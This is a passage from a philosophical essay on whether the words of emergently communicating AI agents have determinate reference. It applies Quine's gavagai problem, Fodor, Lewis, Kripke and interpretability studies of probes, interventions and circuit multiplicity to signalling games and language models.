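| Black rabbit with a white ear, "wi ea" | yes | true | false (wrong) | true |

Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, presents these options as a trilemma for anyone who defends the part reading. Evans tried some plausible alternatives and showed that they failed but, as Williams notes, he didn't claim to have excluded every possible one.

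Williams then builds an alternative that passes all four tests. In this alternative, "wi" is true of a part if the whole it belongs to is white on the outside, and the other word in the message determines which whole is relevant. For example, the tip of a black rabbit's white ear belongs both to the ear and to the rabbit. "Wi" is true of the tip in "wi ea", where the relevant whole is the ear, but false of it in "wi ga", where the relevant whole is the rabbit.

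Williams points out that some philosophers already let a word change what it is true of in a similar way, so doing so here may not be cheating. Suppose a sculptor made a statue 35 years ago from a lump of clay that is millions of years old. On one view, the statue and the lump are now the same thing, which is 35 years old when we think of it as a statue and millions of years old when we think of it as clay. Williams's "wi" works the same way, but with regions of space instead of periods of time.

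### Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear

Jerry Fodor developed a related argument in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). He held that the content of a mental symbol is the information it carries about the world, but this information can't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. His solution was to look at how speakers use "and". *Fodor on Inscrutability* (Wakefield, 2003) describes this solution as combining informational and inferential elements.

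Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, retell Fodor's triangle example with rabbits. We ask a speaker whether something is both a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit. If the words mean what they seem to, the speaker will always say no, because nothing is both. But if they mean "part of a rabbit" and "part of the front half of a rabbit", the speaker should sometimes say yes, because an eye is both.

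In the two-word code, the corresponding message is "ga ea". Any part of a rabbit's ear is both a rabbit part and an ear part, so on the part reading "ga ea" should be acceptable whenever a rabbit's ear is in view. If the agents never accept it, that seems to count against the part reading.

To use this test, the observer must know what it means to put two words together. "Ga ea" might mean that one thing is both ga and ea, or only that there is a ga and there is an ea. On the second interpretation, it would be true of nearly every photograph of a rabbit, whichever reading of "ga" was right. The observer could check how the agents use "wi ga". If they don't send it for a black rabbit beside a white hutch, then "wi" and "ga" must apply to the same thing, and perhaps "ga" and "ea" do as well.

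Quine would say that the observer has a choice at this step. The observer could replace "apply to the same thing" with "apply to parts of the same whole", where each word determines the kind of whole. "Ga ea" would then require a rabbit that is the same whole as an ear. No such rabbit exists, so the message would be false on the part reading too. The observer can therefore keep a strange meaning of "ga" by also giving the word order a strange meaning.

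Williams tries a similar repair but is less satisfied with it. He lets the words for "rabbit" and "ear" depend on the relevant whole, just as "white" did. "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is then false as long as the relevant whole stays the same throughout the sentence. But he had allowed the whole to change mid-sentence in other cases, and he finds no good reason to forbid that here. Suppose someone tugs a black rabbit's white ear and says, "This is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit." Most of us would take this as a pun, but on the part reading it could be literally true.

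Williams therefore regards Fodor's case as a serious problem for the part reading. He finds no similar problem for the reading on which "rabbit" is true of rabbit stages, where the corresponding sentence, "Something is both a statue and a lump of clay", sounds fine. On his analysis, structure counts against Quine's part reading, but the stage reading does nearly as well as the ordinary one.

### One part for each rabbit

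Both arguments rely on a rabbit having many parts, some of them white and some of them ears. A Quinean can avoid them by choosing one part of each rabbit. "Ga" could be true of the front halves of rabbits, "ea" of the front halves of ears, "hu" of the front halves of hutches, and "wi" of the front halves of white things.

The black rabbit with a white foot is no longer a problem. Its front half is the front half of a black thing, so "wi ga" is false. The front half of a white ear is the front half of a white thing, so "wi ea" is true. Nothing is both the front half of a rabbit and the front half of an ear, so "ga ea" is always false. The reading works because it replaces every object with a proxy, as in the example of the three lamps. It will also work for longer messages, provided no two objects have the same front half.

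Williams doubts that anyone could prove the same for Quine's original alternatives, rabbit stages and rabbit parts. Each new combination of words can conflict with a reading that assigns many overlapping parts to one rabbit, but a reading that gives each object exactly one proxy fits every combination, however rich the code becomes.

Evans had an answer that might apply here, but it doesn't rule out the front-half reading. According to a note by Williams, Evans thought a word should be true of things whose boundaries its users are sensitive to. To decide whether to send "wi ga", an agent has to check for white all the way to the edge of the rabbit, and the line between the front and back halves makes no difference. This is a good reason to mention whole rabbits when we explain what the agents do. But the front-half reading implies the same sensitivity, because a front half counts as "wi"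 only if the whole rabbit is white.

### Does a complicated reading have to be false?

If an interpretation fits every signal the agents would ever send, only its complexity counts against it. Williams says Evans's more basic complaint was that Quine had overlooked simplicity as a constraint on theories of meaning.

Preferring the ordinary reading of "ga" because it is simpler makes the observer's work easier, but it doesn't show that the front-half reading is false. Scientists often treat simplicity as evidence, as when an astronomer whose measurements fit both an ellipse and a more elaborate curve bets on the ellipse. The planet's position next year can show whether that bet was right, because the two curves predict different positions. The two readings of "ga" always predict the same signals, so observing what the agents send can't show which reading is right.

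A reading's simplicity also depends on the language we state it in. "Front half of a white thing" is longer than "white" because English has a short word for white things and none for their front halves. In a language with the opposite vocabulary, the ordinary reading would look complicated.

Williams offers a comparison that depends less on the length of words. He writes rules for a fragment of English on three readings and counts the special relations each needs. The ordinary reading needs one, for talk about what might have been, and even that is optional. The stage reading adds a relation that links the stages of one object over time, and the part reading adds another that links its parts in space. But the added complexity may be smaller than it looks. Anyone who says that "ga" is true of whole rabbits must also be able to say which parts belong to the same rabbit, which is the information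 the extra relation supplies.

A stronger argument appeals to explanation. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero asked whether attempts to explain mental content in natural terms had failed. Several philosophers replied that these attempts had not solved the gavagai problem. Frances Egan pointed out that the relations these theories posit between a mental state and cows also hold between that state and undetached cow parts. Dan Ryder replied that natural explanations pick out whole objects. For example, nobody explains why protons attract electrons by mentioning undetached parts of protons. He concluded that a visual system that evolved to track objects represents objects. Ryder admitted he was assuming that some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others, but thought anyone who denied this would have to give up realism about much more than meaning.

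Brook and Stainton have a similar proposal. They argue that Fodor's test finds only a difference in which sentences a speaker is willing to combine, and that nothing ties this difference to a difference in content. They prefer to say that "rabbit" means rabbits because rabbits have different causal powers from their parts, and those powers explain why the word goes with rabbits.

This is plausible for an animal that hunts rabbits, because it chases and eats whole rabbits. It is less clear for agents that only look at photographs. A camera records light from the side of the rabbit that faces it, and that side is an undetached part, so the part may be a more immediate cause of the sender's signal than the whole rabbit. For these agents, a reading's complexity so far seems more an inconvenience than evidence that the reading is false. It would become evidence if the simpler reading also described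 how the agents produced their messages.

### What inference can settle

Bergman argues that human beliefs have determinate contents because they serve as both premises and conclusions in inference. He calls the argument "somewhat impressionistic" and applies it to beliefs, not sentences.

Philosophers can identify the content of the frog's state either with what triggers it or with what makes the tongue's action succeed. Bergman argues that inference removes both options.

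If many different combinations of evidence can lead to the same belief, no single trigger can be its content. Someone could still say that the belief represents a long list of triggers joined by "or". Bergman's answer, which he takes from Fred Dretske, is that learning changes the list. A frog might learn to ignore a small dark thing that appears after the pop of an airgun. If its state meant "small dark thing", the frog would now fail to register something true, even though it had become better at catching food. Bergman finds it more natural to say that the state represented flies, or edible things, all along. He also reports Peter Schulte's suggestion, in reply, that the content might simply change as the frog learns.

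A similar argument applies to the effect. We can use the belief that it is raining to decide to take an umbrella or cancel a picnic, or to infer that the river will rise, so no single action defines success. Bergman proposes that the content is the condition that normally helps any use of the belief succeed, which here is that it is raining.

If the argument works, it settles which condition a whole belief represents, but not what the parts of the belief refer to. In the code for the three lamps, the obvious and rotated readings of P n1 are always true together, so any action that benefits from one being true benefits equally from the other being true.

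Adding inferences between messages doesn't help. Suppose an agent accepts "P n1" and "if P n1, then P n2", and infers "P n2". Every message is true in the same circumstances on both readings, so an inference that preserves truth on one reading also preserves it on the other. Inference can therefore reduce the kind of indeterminacy that Bergman finds in the frog, but not Quine's kind. Bergman could reply that we believe just the condition, and that the rotated reading gives the belief no rival content. But then he would be agreeing with Quine that nothing settles what the parts refer to.

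Most agents in signalling games don't make inferences of this kind. The receiver in the lamp game simply presses a button in response to a signal, and a receiver that picks a photograph needs to do little more. If inference makes content determinate, longer messages alone aren't enough. The agents would have to combine what they learned from different messages and use the result for more than one purpose.

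### Two ways for parts to combine

An observer has to know whether a message has parts before asking what those parts refer to. Planer and Godfrey-Smith argue that structure counts only if it affects how agents produce and interpret signals, so a message of six symbols may not have six parts. In one of their examples, each message is a string of a's and b's, but the receiver responds only to the ratio of a's to b's, so the order of the letters is not part of the code.

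Planer and Godfrey-Smith reserve the word "syntax" for codes in which order matters and a general rule connects order with meaning. In the binary number 101, for example, the digit on the right counts ones, the next twos and the next fours, so the number is five. If we shuffled the meanings so that 101 meant twelve and 110 meant three, people could still memorize the code, and the order of the digits would still distinguish one number from another. But no rule would connect a digit's position with what it contributes to the meaning, so the code would no longer have syntax.

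Even when the parts do matter, they can combine in different ways. In *Toward the Emergence of Nontrivial Compositionality* (2020), the philosopher Shane Steinert-Threlkeld calls a code trivially compositional if a complex message always means that all its parts apply. "White rabbit" works like this, because a white rabbit is something that is white and is a rabbit. "Not a rabbit" works differently, because "not" changes the meaning of the words after it instead of describing a set of things on its own.

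Whether the agents' code is trivially compositional can depend on how its words are read. On the ordinary reading, "wi ga" is trivially compositional because it applies to whatever is both white and a rabbit. On Williams's repaired part reading, it is not, because "wi" has no definite meaning until another word supplies the relevant whole. On the front-half reading, it is trivially compositional again. An observer who reports that agents have developed a trivially compositional code has therefore already chosen between these readings.

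### Can agents generalise without words for attributes?

Computer scientists have often hoped that agents would develop compositional codes because these allow agents to describe things they have never seen. An agent with words for "blue" and "triangle" can describe the first blue triangle it sees. Peters and colleagues list work that questions both the importance of compositionality and its connection with generalisation.

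Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave an early reason for doubt in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog*. One agent saw an object with a shape, a colour and a style, each with four possible values, so there were 64 objects. To find out two of the three attributes, the other agent asked two one-symbol questions, got a one-symbol answer to each, and then named the two values. The researchers tested the agents on objects not seen in training, where guessing would get both values right one time in sixteen.

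| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Did the answerer remember earlier exchanges? | Both values right | At least one value right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 26% | 79% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38% | 88% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74% | 95% |

With 64 answer symbols, the answerer could give each object its own name. With 12, it could still name each object by combining its two answers, which allow 144 combinations. The agents settled on a code that people could recognise as questions about attributes and answers giving their values only after the researchers cut the number of answer symbols to four and removed the answerer's memory.

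Even that code can be divided in more than one way. The answerer used the same four symbols for colours, shapes and styles. Suppose one of them meant "blue" after a question about colour and "triangle" after a question about shape. We could say that the symbol is ambiguous, that it always means "the second value of the attribute in question", or that only the question and answer together have a meaning. All three descriptions predict the same exchanges.

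Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, trained agents to reconstruct lists of attributes from messages. In one set-up, the inputs had two attributes with 100 possible values each, and the messages were three symbols long. The researchers kept a tenth of the 10,000 combinations out of training. When the number of possible inputs was large enough, agents learned to communicate about combinations they had never met. The more compositional codes, by measures such as topographic similarity, didn't generalise any better than the others, but new agents learned them more easily.

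It may be hard to see how a code could handle new combinations without words for the attributes. Here is a small artificial example:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | k r | l t | m s |
| Green | l s | m r | k t |
| Blue | m t | k s | l r |

The symbol k, like the other five, appears once in every row and once in every column, so a receiver that sees k at the start of a message learns nothing about the colour alone or the size alone. Yet the code follows a rule. If the colours and the sizes are each numbered 0, 1 and 2, and counting starts again from 0 after 2, the first symbol gives the colour plus the size, and the second gives the colour plus twice the size. A receiver that worked out this rule from eight of the items could interpret the message for the ninth without having seen it before.

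An observer who looked for a word for "red" would not find one and might conclude that the code was not compositional. But another observer could call an item "kay" if it is red and small, green and large, or blue and medium, and define five similar words for the other symbols. Each symbol then has its own meaning, and a message means that both its symbols apply. The code is perfectly and trivially compositional when measured against these attributes.

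We naturally prefer colour and size to "kay", and the designer's score may favour them too, if it rewards the receiver for getting only the colour right. But nothing in the messages themselves requires this preference. Researchers who measure compositionality start with a list of attributes, just as those who calculate informational content start with a list of states.

Dividing a message into parts therefore means proposing a hypothesis about both the message and the world. We can test some of these hypotheses easily by changing one symbol and seeing what happens to the receiver's answer. In the code above, replacing k with l changes both the colour and the size, which refutes the idea that the first symbol is a word for colour. Other hypotheses are harder to tell apart. When Boldt and Mortensen's program linked the string 7, 7 to "not blue", the string might have been a single word for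 the other colours or a word for "not" followed by a word for "blue". If a 7 also appeared in the messages for "not red" and "not square", that would favour the second division. If no other message helped to decide between them, there might be no reason to say that the string had parts at all, and then, for Quine, there would be no question about what those parts referred to.

### Codes that start from a human language

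The agents in these experiments begin with no language, whereas agents built on large language models have already learned most of a language from human writing. When agents of the second kind develop a code together, an observer doesn't have to interpret it from scratch, as Quine's linguist must.

Some of the conventions that artificial agents form don't raise the question of reference. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired language models and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a fixed list. A shared name spread through the population, although no agent was told to aim for one. Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish between signals used to match an act to a state of the world and signals used to match one agent's act to another's. The models only had to match each other, so the name they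 settled on is a convention but doesn't describe anything.

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2025), in *Searching for Structure*, gave language models unstructured artificial words for a set of items and had them use the words in a discrimination task. As the models used the words and passed them on, the vocabularies became more structured and easier to learn, though some degenerated in ways that human languages do not. The models received the items as text descriptions, so they didn't have to discover that the items had attributes. A structured vocabulary here is therefore weaker evidence about how a code divides up the world than it would be if the agents had started from pixels.

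An inherited language makes the biggest difference when the agents can use it to talk about the code. Suppose two language models adopt "ga" as a new word for rabbits. We can ask them in English whether anything could be both a ga and an ear, how many gas there are in a photograph of one rabbit, and whether a black rabbit with a white foot is a white ga. These questions are Evans's and Fodor's tests in a form we could never give the urn learners. If the models answer as English speakers would about "rabbit", we have good reason to translate "ga" as "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part".

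However, a model's explanation of a word may not match how it uses the word. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. When the researchers then rewarded the pair only for the final German, the English in the middle drifted away from ordinary English. The agents still used English words, but a reader who took the words in their ordinary sense would have been misled. In such a case, the observer has to study how the agents use the words, as with any other emergent code.

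Even without drift, the tests rely on the English words "both", "how many" and "ear". Quine would say that we can reinterpret these words along with "ga", and that translating "ga" as "rabbit" only connects one word to another. Someone who agrees with Searle that English speakers mean rabbits and not rabbit parts can reply that this connection is enough, provided the models mean by "rabbit" what English speakers do.

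## Do the agents' internal states settle the meaning?

Quine's linguist could question speakers but could not look inside them. Researchers who have trained two networks can read every weight in both, record what each cell (one of the small computing units in a network) does for any photograph, and change any part of either network. Chomsky thought that facts beyond behaviour might settle what speakers mean, and for artificial agents all such facts are available. These facts might even show whether the simpler reading of "ga" also describes how the agents produce their messages. But researchers have to interpret what they find inside a network, such as a cell that turns on for photographs of dogs, just as they have to interpret signal A.

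### What probes and interventions show

Take the sender whose training photographs of dogs all had a bright patch in the upper left. Suppose one of its cells turns on for dogs and another for bright patches, but only the patch cell connects to the output. The sender sends A when the patch cell is on and B when it is off.

| Photograph | Dog cell | Patch cell | Signal | Signal if we switch off the dog cell | Signal if we switch off the patch cell |
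|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog by day, with patch | on | on | A | A | B |
| Dog at night, no patch | on | off | B | B | B |
| Cat with patch | off | on | A | A | B |
| Cat without patch | off | off | B | B | B |

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal activity. Here a probe for dogs and a probe for patches would both always be right, because each could read the corresponding cell. Probes therefore show that both properties can be decoded from the sender's internal states, but not which one the sender uses. To find that out, researchers need an intervention, which changes some of the internal activity and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Switching off the dog cell never changes the signal, while switching off the patch cell changes it from A to B.

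A probe may succeed without finding anything the network learned, because even an untrained network can pass on information from its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which the standard statistics of the time linked activity in a dead salmon's brain to the emotions in photographs it was shown. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an older language model. Probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on copies of the network with random weights.

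*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) applies the same distinction, between the information a sender encodes and the information a receiver uses, to language models that send each other internal activity instead of words. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers test agents of this kind by swapping one entry in a table of facts, leaving the first agent's own context unchanged, and checking whether the final answer follows the new entry. They also give the receiver messages from other examples. If the answer follows the new entry, the message must carry information about that entry, and not just give the receiver more to compute with.

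### Which readings they can separate

Testing a sender on new photographs can be enough to show whether it responds to dogs or to bright patches. Intervening on its internal states also explains why it responds that way. That explanation matters more on Neander's view of meaning than on the functional account.

Interventions can do more to separate statements from instructions. Suppose a receiver has learned both to press the left button and to pick the red tile when it gets A. A might turn on a single cell that drives both acts, or it might trigger each act separately. If switching off one cell disrupts both acts, the receiver has something like a general-purpose record that the light is red, which favours "the light is red" over "press left". In the original lamp game the receiver has only one kind of act, so no cell could serve as such a record.

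Interventions can also show that the two agents use A for different properties. For example, switching off the sender's dog cell might change its signal, while the receiver's choice depends on a patch cell.

In the three-lamp case, cutting the wire from lamp a would stop the sender from reporting P n1 correctly, while cutting the wire from lamp b would make no difference to that message. If names refer to what causes their use, this favours the obvious reading, on which n1 refers to lamp a. Putnam objected that "names refer to what causes their use" is just another sentence whose words we can reinterpret. Lewis replied that the theory requires names to refer to their causes, not just that a sentence saying so come out true. This is a good reply to Putnam, but cutting the wires wouldn't show that names refer to what causes their use.

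Probes and interventions don't help determine whether a signal means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". To train a probe for rabbits, researchers label each photograph according to whether it shows a rabbit. The labels for undetached rabbit parts would be the same, so the probe would be too. For the same reason, an intervention that removed the information about rabbits would also remove the information about undetached rabbit parts.

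Probes also depend on what researchers decide to look for. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* gives this as a reason to study what agents choose to send each other instead of only probing their internal states. But anyone who interprets the messages must also decide which attributes to compare them with.

### Many explanations for one small network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's internals to work out which algorithm it has learned. If each network had only one such explanation, they could at least agree on what its internal states do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are unique in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search very thoroughly.

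One of their networks had two hidden layers of three cells each. It had learned a function called XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if it finds either.

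The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the cells in each circuit as steps in a calculation, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

Next they worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for cells whose states matched its steps. To test a match, they replaced a cell's activity with the activity it would have had for a different input, and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms, but found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

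As the hidden layers grew from two cells to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run a full search on a large language model, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

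These numbers are less of a problem for the meaning of signals than they seem. All the explanations of the XOR network agree on which output goes with which input. Similarly, thousands of explanations of a sender could agree that it sends A for red lamps and disagree only about the steps in between. The disagreement would matter for readings that depend on those steps, such as whether a receiver has a single cell for "red" that drives two different acts.

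More interventions can also rule out some of the rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which comes from the same French research unit as Méloux and colleagues' paper, works through a minimal example. In terms of the lamp game, the sender has two cells that both turn on when the lamp is red, and it sends A if at least one of them is on. Three explanations fit its ordinary behaviour:

| | Red lamp | Green lamp | Green lamp, first cell forced on | Green lamp, second cell forced on |
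|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender does | A | B | A | A |
| "Only the first cell matters" | A | B | A | B (wrong) |
| "Only the second cell matters" | A | B | B (wrong) | A |
| "Either cell is enough" | A | B | A | A |

Without the interventions, a researcher who preferred the simplest explanation would reject the correct one and be unable to choose between the other two, which are mirror images. Forcing the cells on leaves only the correct explanation. In this example, the meaning of the cells was underdetermined, not indeterminate. But the 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed similar tests, so interventions don't always leave a single explanation.

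Some evidence suggests that rival explanations often differ in measurable ways. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts Méloux and colleagues' premise, varies seven of the choices researchers make when looking for circuits, and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

To avoid trivial overcounting, Méloux and colleagues treated two explanations as the same if they differed only in swapping 0 and 1 inside the network. This makes sense for their purposes, but the rotated reading of the three lamps is also a kind of relabelling, so a researcher who found the one true mechanism, up to relabelling, would still not have answered Quine.

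Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations may not need to be unique as long as they help people predict and control the network. *Dead Salmons* denies that a network has a single correct explanation. It argues that there is an objectively best explanation once researchers choose the questions it should answer, the kinds of explanation to allow and the way to measure errors. Someone who believes that each network runs one true algorithm can accept this too, but still needs evidence of which algorithm it is.

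### Natural properties, simplicity and value

Philosophers have proposed ways to choose between readings that all fit the evidence. Lewis proposed that some properties are more eligible to be meant than others because they are more natural, and he used this idea against Putnam in 1984. On his account, as *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains, a few properties, perhaps including mass and charge, are perfectly natural. The longer another property's shortest definition in terms of these, the less natural that property is. The best reading of a language balances fitting how people use it against assigning natural properties to its words.

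On the rotated reading of the lamps, P means "comes just after a lamp that is on", which takes longer to define than "is on". Lewis's rule therefore favours the obvious reading. The rule also avoids the objection that simplicity depends on the language used to state a reading, because every definition has to start from the same natural properties.

For networks that process photographs, however, the rule may give unwelcome results. Brightness is much closer to physics than being a dog is, so if A fits dogs and bright patches equally well, Lewis's rule seems to favour the patch. Most people would find "dog" the more natural category, but perhaps in a different sense of "natural". *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* separates naturalness in metaphysics from naturalness in learning from experience. From experience, it is reasonable to expect emeralds to go on being green,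 but not to expect them to be "grue", a made-up property that applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things otherwise.

If Lewis is right that some properties are natural, researchers could discover which ones, but that would not show that meaning favours them. Someone could define a relation just like reference except that it favoured unnatural properties, and the agents' behaviour and internal states would fit it equally well. Lewis could answer that this relation is not what we call reference. But then his rule is part of what we mean by "reference", not a further fact about the agents.

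*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that simplicity is one of several virtues that give researchers a reason to think an explanation of a network is true. As with the astronomer's two curves, simplicity gives such a reason only where a later test could tell the rival explanations apart. It may also fail to single out one explanation, as Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments. They ask whether a completely different explanation should be rejected just because it needs one more cell.

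In *Value-based interpretationism*, Phillips (2023) tries to do without natural properties. Like Lewis, she thinks a community's words have whatever meanings the best interpretation of its language assigns them. But she judges interpretations partly by how valuable they are to the community.

One of Phillips's examples is the sentence "I hereby appoint you Secretary of State", said by a president. We can reassign every referent, as with the three lamps, so that "I" refers to someone else but the truth conditions of the whole sentence stay the same. But she argues that an appointment succeeds only if "I" refers to the person making it, and the new referent probably has no power to appoint anyone. On the reassigned interpretation, people would never have made the appointments and promises they think they made.

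Phillips accepts that everyone would carry on exactly as before, since they would still believe in the appointments. She thinks they would still be worse off, because they would have many false beliefs and so be less rational in one sense. A critic could reply that an interpretation doesn't become correct because it would be better for us if it were. Phillips can answer that, on her view, the correct interpretation is just the best one. Again, we can discover what people value, but the link between value and meaning is part of the theory.

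She designed her account for human communities and assumed that the contents of people's beliefs are already settled. The agents in the lamp game don't appoint anyone or make promises, and they earn the same rewards on every reading of their signals. Unless something else about the agents has value, the account gives no reason to prefer one reading to another.

### Which rule does a network follow?

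Saul Kripke raised a different problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. They think they have always meant addition by "plus". But everything they have done so far also fits "quus", a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke asks what makes it true that they meant addition rather than quus.

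Kripke argues that a person's disposition to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57 doesn't settle what they mean by "plus", because people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If they meant whatever function their answers would follow, these mistakes would be correct answers for some stranger function. What someone means determines how they should answer, which can differ from how they would answer.

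A trained network makes the problem easy to see, because we can find out everything it is disposed to do. Suppose a sender has learned to send A for red lamps and B for green ones. We then show it an orange lamp for the first time, and it sends A. A may mean "red", in which case the sender has made a mistake, or it may mean "red or orange", in which case the signal is correct. The network's weights determine its response to every possible colour, but both readings fit all of those responses. Tracing the signal through the network does not help either. We might find that one cell responds to both red and orange, but we would still not know whether it was supposed to respond to both.

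We could define mistakes as malfunctions. If a memory chip fails and the sender sends B for a red lamp, that looks like a malfunction because the sender's trained weights would have produced A. Kripke considered this answer for machines in general and replied that what counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. In our example, though, the chip is working and the weights have not changed since training.

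The rewards offer a standard that doesn't come from the sender's own dispositions. On the functional account, A means the condition that explains why acting on it was rewarded. But there were no orange lamps in training, so the lamp in every rewarded round fit "red", "red or orange" and "not green". The program that gives the rewards might still settle whether orange counts as red in the game, for example by rewarding a left press for any light above a certain wavelength. A critic could object that this is the programmer's rule and not the sender's, since two senders trained on the same lamps could receive the same rewards under programs that differ only on orange.

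### Does meaning need intentions?

Human speakers' intentions seem to supply the missing standard. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have no meaning without such intentions, and that language models don't have them.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and will naturally take her to mean that kind. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false. If so, what she said depends on her intention and not on the most sensible interpretation. They extend the argument to every word, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to connect a speaker to one of them.

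These intentions need not be conscious. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit belief is a system of internal states that match things in the world and vary with them, and an implicit intention is a link between such states and what the speaker does. They argue that a language model lacks both, because its training only teaches it which fragments of text tend to follow others. They add that a model represents the word "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true only of the initial list, since later layers adjust the numbers to fit the surrounding words. But they could reply that structure alone never fixes an interpretation. For example, a circuit that computes "and" could be interpreted as handling true and false sentences, or just high and low voltages.

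They conclude that people give a model's outputs only an "ersatz" meaning, by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. We might do the same with a trail in the sand that happened to look like a sentence, even if we knew an ant had made it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye write about language models, and it isn't obvious what their argument implies for agents that learned a code from reward alone. Such agents have no existing language whose conventions they could follow, and an urn learner has no beliefs about how its partner will understand it. If meaning needs these things, A has no meaning in the lamp game, and all our readings of it are ersatz. However, unlike a language model trained only on text, the sender has internal states that vary with the lamp and cause its signals. It may therefore come closer to having implicit intentions than a far more capable language model. Hattiangadi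 and Schoubye would probably say that this is not enough, since they point out that not every effect represents its cause.

Defenders of functional content would agree that causation is not enough, but add a history of success rather than an intention. The ant's trail has no such history, whereas the sender's link between red and A exists because it earned rewards when the receiver acted on A. A hen's food call has a similar history, and these defenders think it means something whether or not the hen intends anything by it. They can also accept that intentions matter for people, who often use words in ways that have no history of success.

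Intentions also don't remove the need for some other account of meaning. Sita's statement is about the flying kind of bat because a particular concept led her to make it, but something must make that concept a concept of bats and not of undetached bat parts. If we gave the sender an inner state to play the same role for rabbits, we would have to ask what makes that state about rabbits and not about undetached rabbit parts.
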